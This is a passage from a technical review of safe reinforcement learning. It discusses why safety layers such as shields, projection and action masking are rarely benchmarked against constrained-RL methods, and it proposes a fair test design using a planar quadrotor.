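A solver that runs out of time causes a similar problem. If it stops early, it may return an action slightly outside the safe set, and if it continues, the action arrives too late for the state it was computed for. The layer therefore needs a safe action in reserve before the solver starts. Fail-safe replacement has one by design. A projection based on a backup policy has one too, because the backup policy's action satisfies the constraints as long as the model is right. The layer has already computed this action for its simulation, so it can execute it at the deadline without further computation.

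## Why the two research communities rarely run the same test

Safety layers come mostly from control engineering and formal verification, while methods that train agents to respect a cost budget come mostly from machine learning. Few experiments include both, and few compare the types of safety layer with each other.

### How small the pool of comparisons is

Krasowski and colleagues searched two databases for English-language papers on reinforcement learning whose titles contain "learning" and a word beginning with "safe", "verif", "formal" or "shield". They narrowed the 620 results to 160 by title and abstract, and then to the 47 that gave hard guarantees. Their overview by application lists 21 papers on replacement, 16 on projection and 10 on masking.

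They name one application study that compared masking with another type of layer, the cruise-control study of ConstraintNet by Brosowsky, Keck and colleagues. Wang's motorway test also compared projection with masking, and Ceusters and colleagues compared replacement with projection, but even with these, only a handful of the 47 studies compared different types of layer.

The count is about three years old and surely too low, but later reviews sort the field by method instead of counting again. Kushwaha and Biron (2025) wrote *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* because general surveys covered these control-theory tools only sparsely. (A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at a target state.) *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews formal methods and leaves other ways of guaranteeing safety to other surveys. Its demonstrations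 compare PPO with and without a shield in two grid worlds.

A recent exception is *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares its method with safety filters, two Lagrangian methods and a trust-region method on eleven simulated robot tasks. An adversary disturbs the robots to provoke violations or stop them from completing the task.

### Simulators without a usable model

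Safety Gymnasium, the most widely used suite for constrained reinforcement learning, gives users no information about the system's dynamics, as *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* points out. Oh and colleagues could build a valid filter there only because their car is safe once it stops.

Many robots have no such resting state. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) introduced a suite of eight tasks that runs on graphics processors. In one task, a two-legged robot has to walk without stepping into hazard zones, and it incurs an extra cost if it falls. A robot that freezes in mid-step will probably fall over, so an engineer would first need an invariant set for walking.

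Shields built by model checking have a similar problem because they need a finite model. Engineers can shrink this model by leaving out details that don't affect safety, such as a drone's destination, and current tools handle billions of states. But a simulator with 40 observed values, each divided into only ten levels, would have $10^{40}$ states. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists obtaining a reliable model among the open challenges.

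Another obstacle is that projection can take much longer than fast simulation. CRAX simulates up to about a million steps per second, so it can simulate a 500-million-step training run in less than ten minutes. The projection by Yun and colleagues took 0.62 milliseconds per decision. Computing 500 million of these projections one after another would take about three and a half days, though computing many in parallel would shorten this.

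### Different definitions of success

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish seven common ways to write a safety constraint. Some limit an expected value or a probability, while others must hold with probability one. Most constrained reinforcement learning limits an expected value, while safety layers are meant to satisfy the constraint with certainty.

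Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its cost, averaged over 128 test episodes, stays below 25. In their speed-limit tasks, each step above the limit adds 1 to the cost, so a policy that speeds for 24 steps in every episode counts as safe. A safety layer that allowed a single such step across all 128 episodes would have an average cost below 0.01, but it would have broken its guarantee.

Their scoring also gives no credit for costs far below the limit. A method wins a task if it earns the most reward among the methods that keep cost under 25. PPO-Lagrangian stayed under the limit in 96% of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty but won only two. P3O, which raises a penalty when the agent exceeds the limit, stayed under it in 71% and won eight. A safety layer with no violations could therefore lose to a policy that earns more reward with a cost just under the limit.

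Data processing can also make a comparison unfair. *Case Study*, part of the documentation for the constrained reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, discards points more than three standard deviations from the mean before comparing the spread of episode costs with the preset limit. That is reasonable for describing typical behaviour, but it could remove the rare accident that a safety layer is meant to prevent.

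Wachi and colleagues prove that part of this gap can be closed. A limit $\xi$ on the total cost of *every* episode is equivalent to a limit $\eta_h$ on the cost of each step $h$, where

$$\eta_0 = \xi, \qquad \eta_{h+1} = \frac{\eta_h - c_h}{\gamma_c}.$$

Here $c_h$ is the cost just incurred and $\gamma_c$ is the discount factor for costs. With a budget of 25 and no discounting, an agent that has already incurred 24 may incur at most 1 in the next step. A safety layer could enforce that if it had a model that predicts the cost. But CPO and the Lagrangian methods limit the *expected* total, and the conversion doesn't turn that limit into a guarantee for every episode.

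### Safe sets that only one layer can use

Safety layers are also hard to compare with each other. All eight general-purpose projection methods in the survey by Krasowski and colleagues work with continuous actions, and the three masking methods that existed before theirs all work with discrete ones. No task suited both kinds of method until Krasowski and colleagues devised a mask for continuous actions.

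The layers also need the safe set in different forms. Fail-safe replacement needs a check of whether one action is safe, projection needs formulas that a solver can use, and masking needs most of the verified set. A fair comparison therefore requires one safety function that all of them can use efficiently, and Krasowski and colleagues describe finding one as a challenge in itself. Definitions of safety also vary by application. Safety can mean avoiding collisions in driving, or keeping supply within 15% of demand in heating.

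### Separate software

Wachi and colleagues list representative methods for each type of constraint and note where the code is available. The table below counts their entries.

| Constraint | Methods listed | In a shared library | Authors' own code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | 23 | 14 | 4 |
| Total cost in every episode | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Every step, with certainty | 10 | 0 | 6 |
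| Other types | 12 | 0 | 6 |

The third row contains the barrier-function method by Cheng and colleagues, the framework by Fisac and colleagues and the learned linear layer. The list is a selection from 2024 and may miss libraries that contain a safety layer, but it shows where library developers put their effort. A researcher can run CPO or PPO-Lagrangian from OmniSafe with little work, but using a barrier-function layer means adapting someone else's research code. According to *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the popular constrained algorithms in these libraries have become the usual baselines for new methods.

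New benchmark suites follow the same pattern. Tomilin and colleagues tested seven constrained-optimisation methods and left model-based methods for future work. In *SafeOR-Gym*, Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) built nine tasks from industrial planning, such as scheduling power plants and blending fuels, and tested only on-policy algorithms from OmniSafe.

SafeOR-Gym is a missed opportunity, because many of its constraints are explicit formulas that a verifier could use. Its environments already correct some actions. In the production-scheduling tasks, the environment reduces a batch too large for the available stock and assigns a cost to the difference between the proposed and executed actions. This closely resembles a hidden projection with an intervention penalty, but because it is part of the task, every algorithm gets it and nobody measures its effect.

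Control toolboxes have the opposite gap. The first experiments with safe-control-gym, the partial exception, included no Lagrangian or trust-region method.

### How much each method may know

Shields need extra knowledge, which *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes as a dynamics model, a predefined safe set or an external supervisor. They can't run on a benchmark that doesn't provide this knowledge. If the benchmark provides an exact model, shields have no violations by construction, and the other methods are tested without information that would have helped them. Goodall and Belardinelli conceded this about their Gaussian-process study.

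The same question applies to knowledge learned from data. Oh and colleagues gave all their methods the same training budget, but did not count the two million steps used to learn the filter.

### When a comparison has no point

One can object that many of these comparisons would be useless. Wachi and colleagues argue that the choice of method should depend solely on the problem. If no model exists, a safety layer isn't an option, and its results on another system don't help the engineer. If a single accident is unacceptable, an agent that satisfies a budget only on average isn't an option either. Krasowski and colleagues see a large role for methods without guarantees in settings where unsafe actions cause no major damage.

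The objection is right about these extremes, but much of robotics lies between them. An engineer often has a rough model and could spend some months improving it, and only a joint test can show whether that is worth the effort. Crashes in a simulator do no harm, so training there weakens the case for a safety layer during training, but it leaves open how the finished policies compare. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* suggests combining the methods by using a shield early in training and gradually lifting it as the policy learns to satisfy the constraints itself.

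### A design for a fair test

A quadrotor moving in a vertical plane would be a good test system. Both the Munich and the Toronto group have used it, its equations are public, and its six state variables are few enough that researchers can compute an invariant set that every safety layer can use.

Having the drone hover inside the safe region would link the test to earlier results. A second task should make safety conflict with reward, for example by having the drone follow a path that partly leaves the permitted region, as Yuan and colleagues did. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* shows this conflict in its grid worlds. A delivery drone whose shield allowed no risk flew a long way around the buildings and earned less reward than drones whose shields allowed a 3% or 5% risk of a crash within 20 steps.

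Sampled replacement, fail-safe replacement, projection and a ray mask should all use one safety function, based on the same invariant set. Methods that only train for safety should have a cost budget of zero, so that they share the layers' goal. They should be tested in two versions, one in which the agent incurs a cost when it leaves the permitted region and one in which it incurs a cost whenever the shared safety function would have rejected its action. The second version warns the agent as early as a layer would, but does not block the action.

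Tomilin and colleagues changed one PPO setting, the margin that limits each policy update, from 0.3 to 0.1. On a block-pushing task, this raised the reward of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81, putting them ahead of the previous leader. The ordinary learning settings affected reward much more than the safety-specific ones. Each method should therefore get the same number of tuning trials, perhaps 50, covering both kinds of settings, and the final runs should use new random seeds.

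In the same study, the 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the mean to either side with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and narrowed only slowly after that. The ProSh and adaptive-shield experiments used three seeds. Ten seeds would be a sensible minimum. Measuring rare violations also requires many test episodes. If a policy has no violations in 128 episodes, its true rate could still be as high as 2.3% at 95% confidence. With none in 10,000 episodes, that limit falls to 0.03%.

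Researchers should report how much of the permitted region the invariant set covers and what share of the verified actions the mask can reach. Without these numbers, readers can't tell whether a low reward comes from the correction method or from an overcautious verifier. Researchers should also test every trained policy with and without the safety layer, including those trained without one.

To test model mismatch when the verifier assumes disturbances of up to 0.1, the test could run at 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2 and 0.3, with these levels fixed in advance. A violation at 0.1 or below would reveal a fault in the code or the proof. The higher levels would show how quickly each method gets worse once its assumptions fail. A second sweep should vary the drone's mass. Some of the penalty and Lagrangian agents should train with random disturbances and masses, since that is how their users would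 prepare them for an uncertain model. Any simulated flights used to learn a model or a filter should count towards that method's training data.

The results should list the hours needed to compute the invariant set, the hours of training, and the average and slowest decision times on a named processor. Tomilin and colleagues name theirs, an Nvidia H100, but the decision times for a drone should be measured on its onboard computer.
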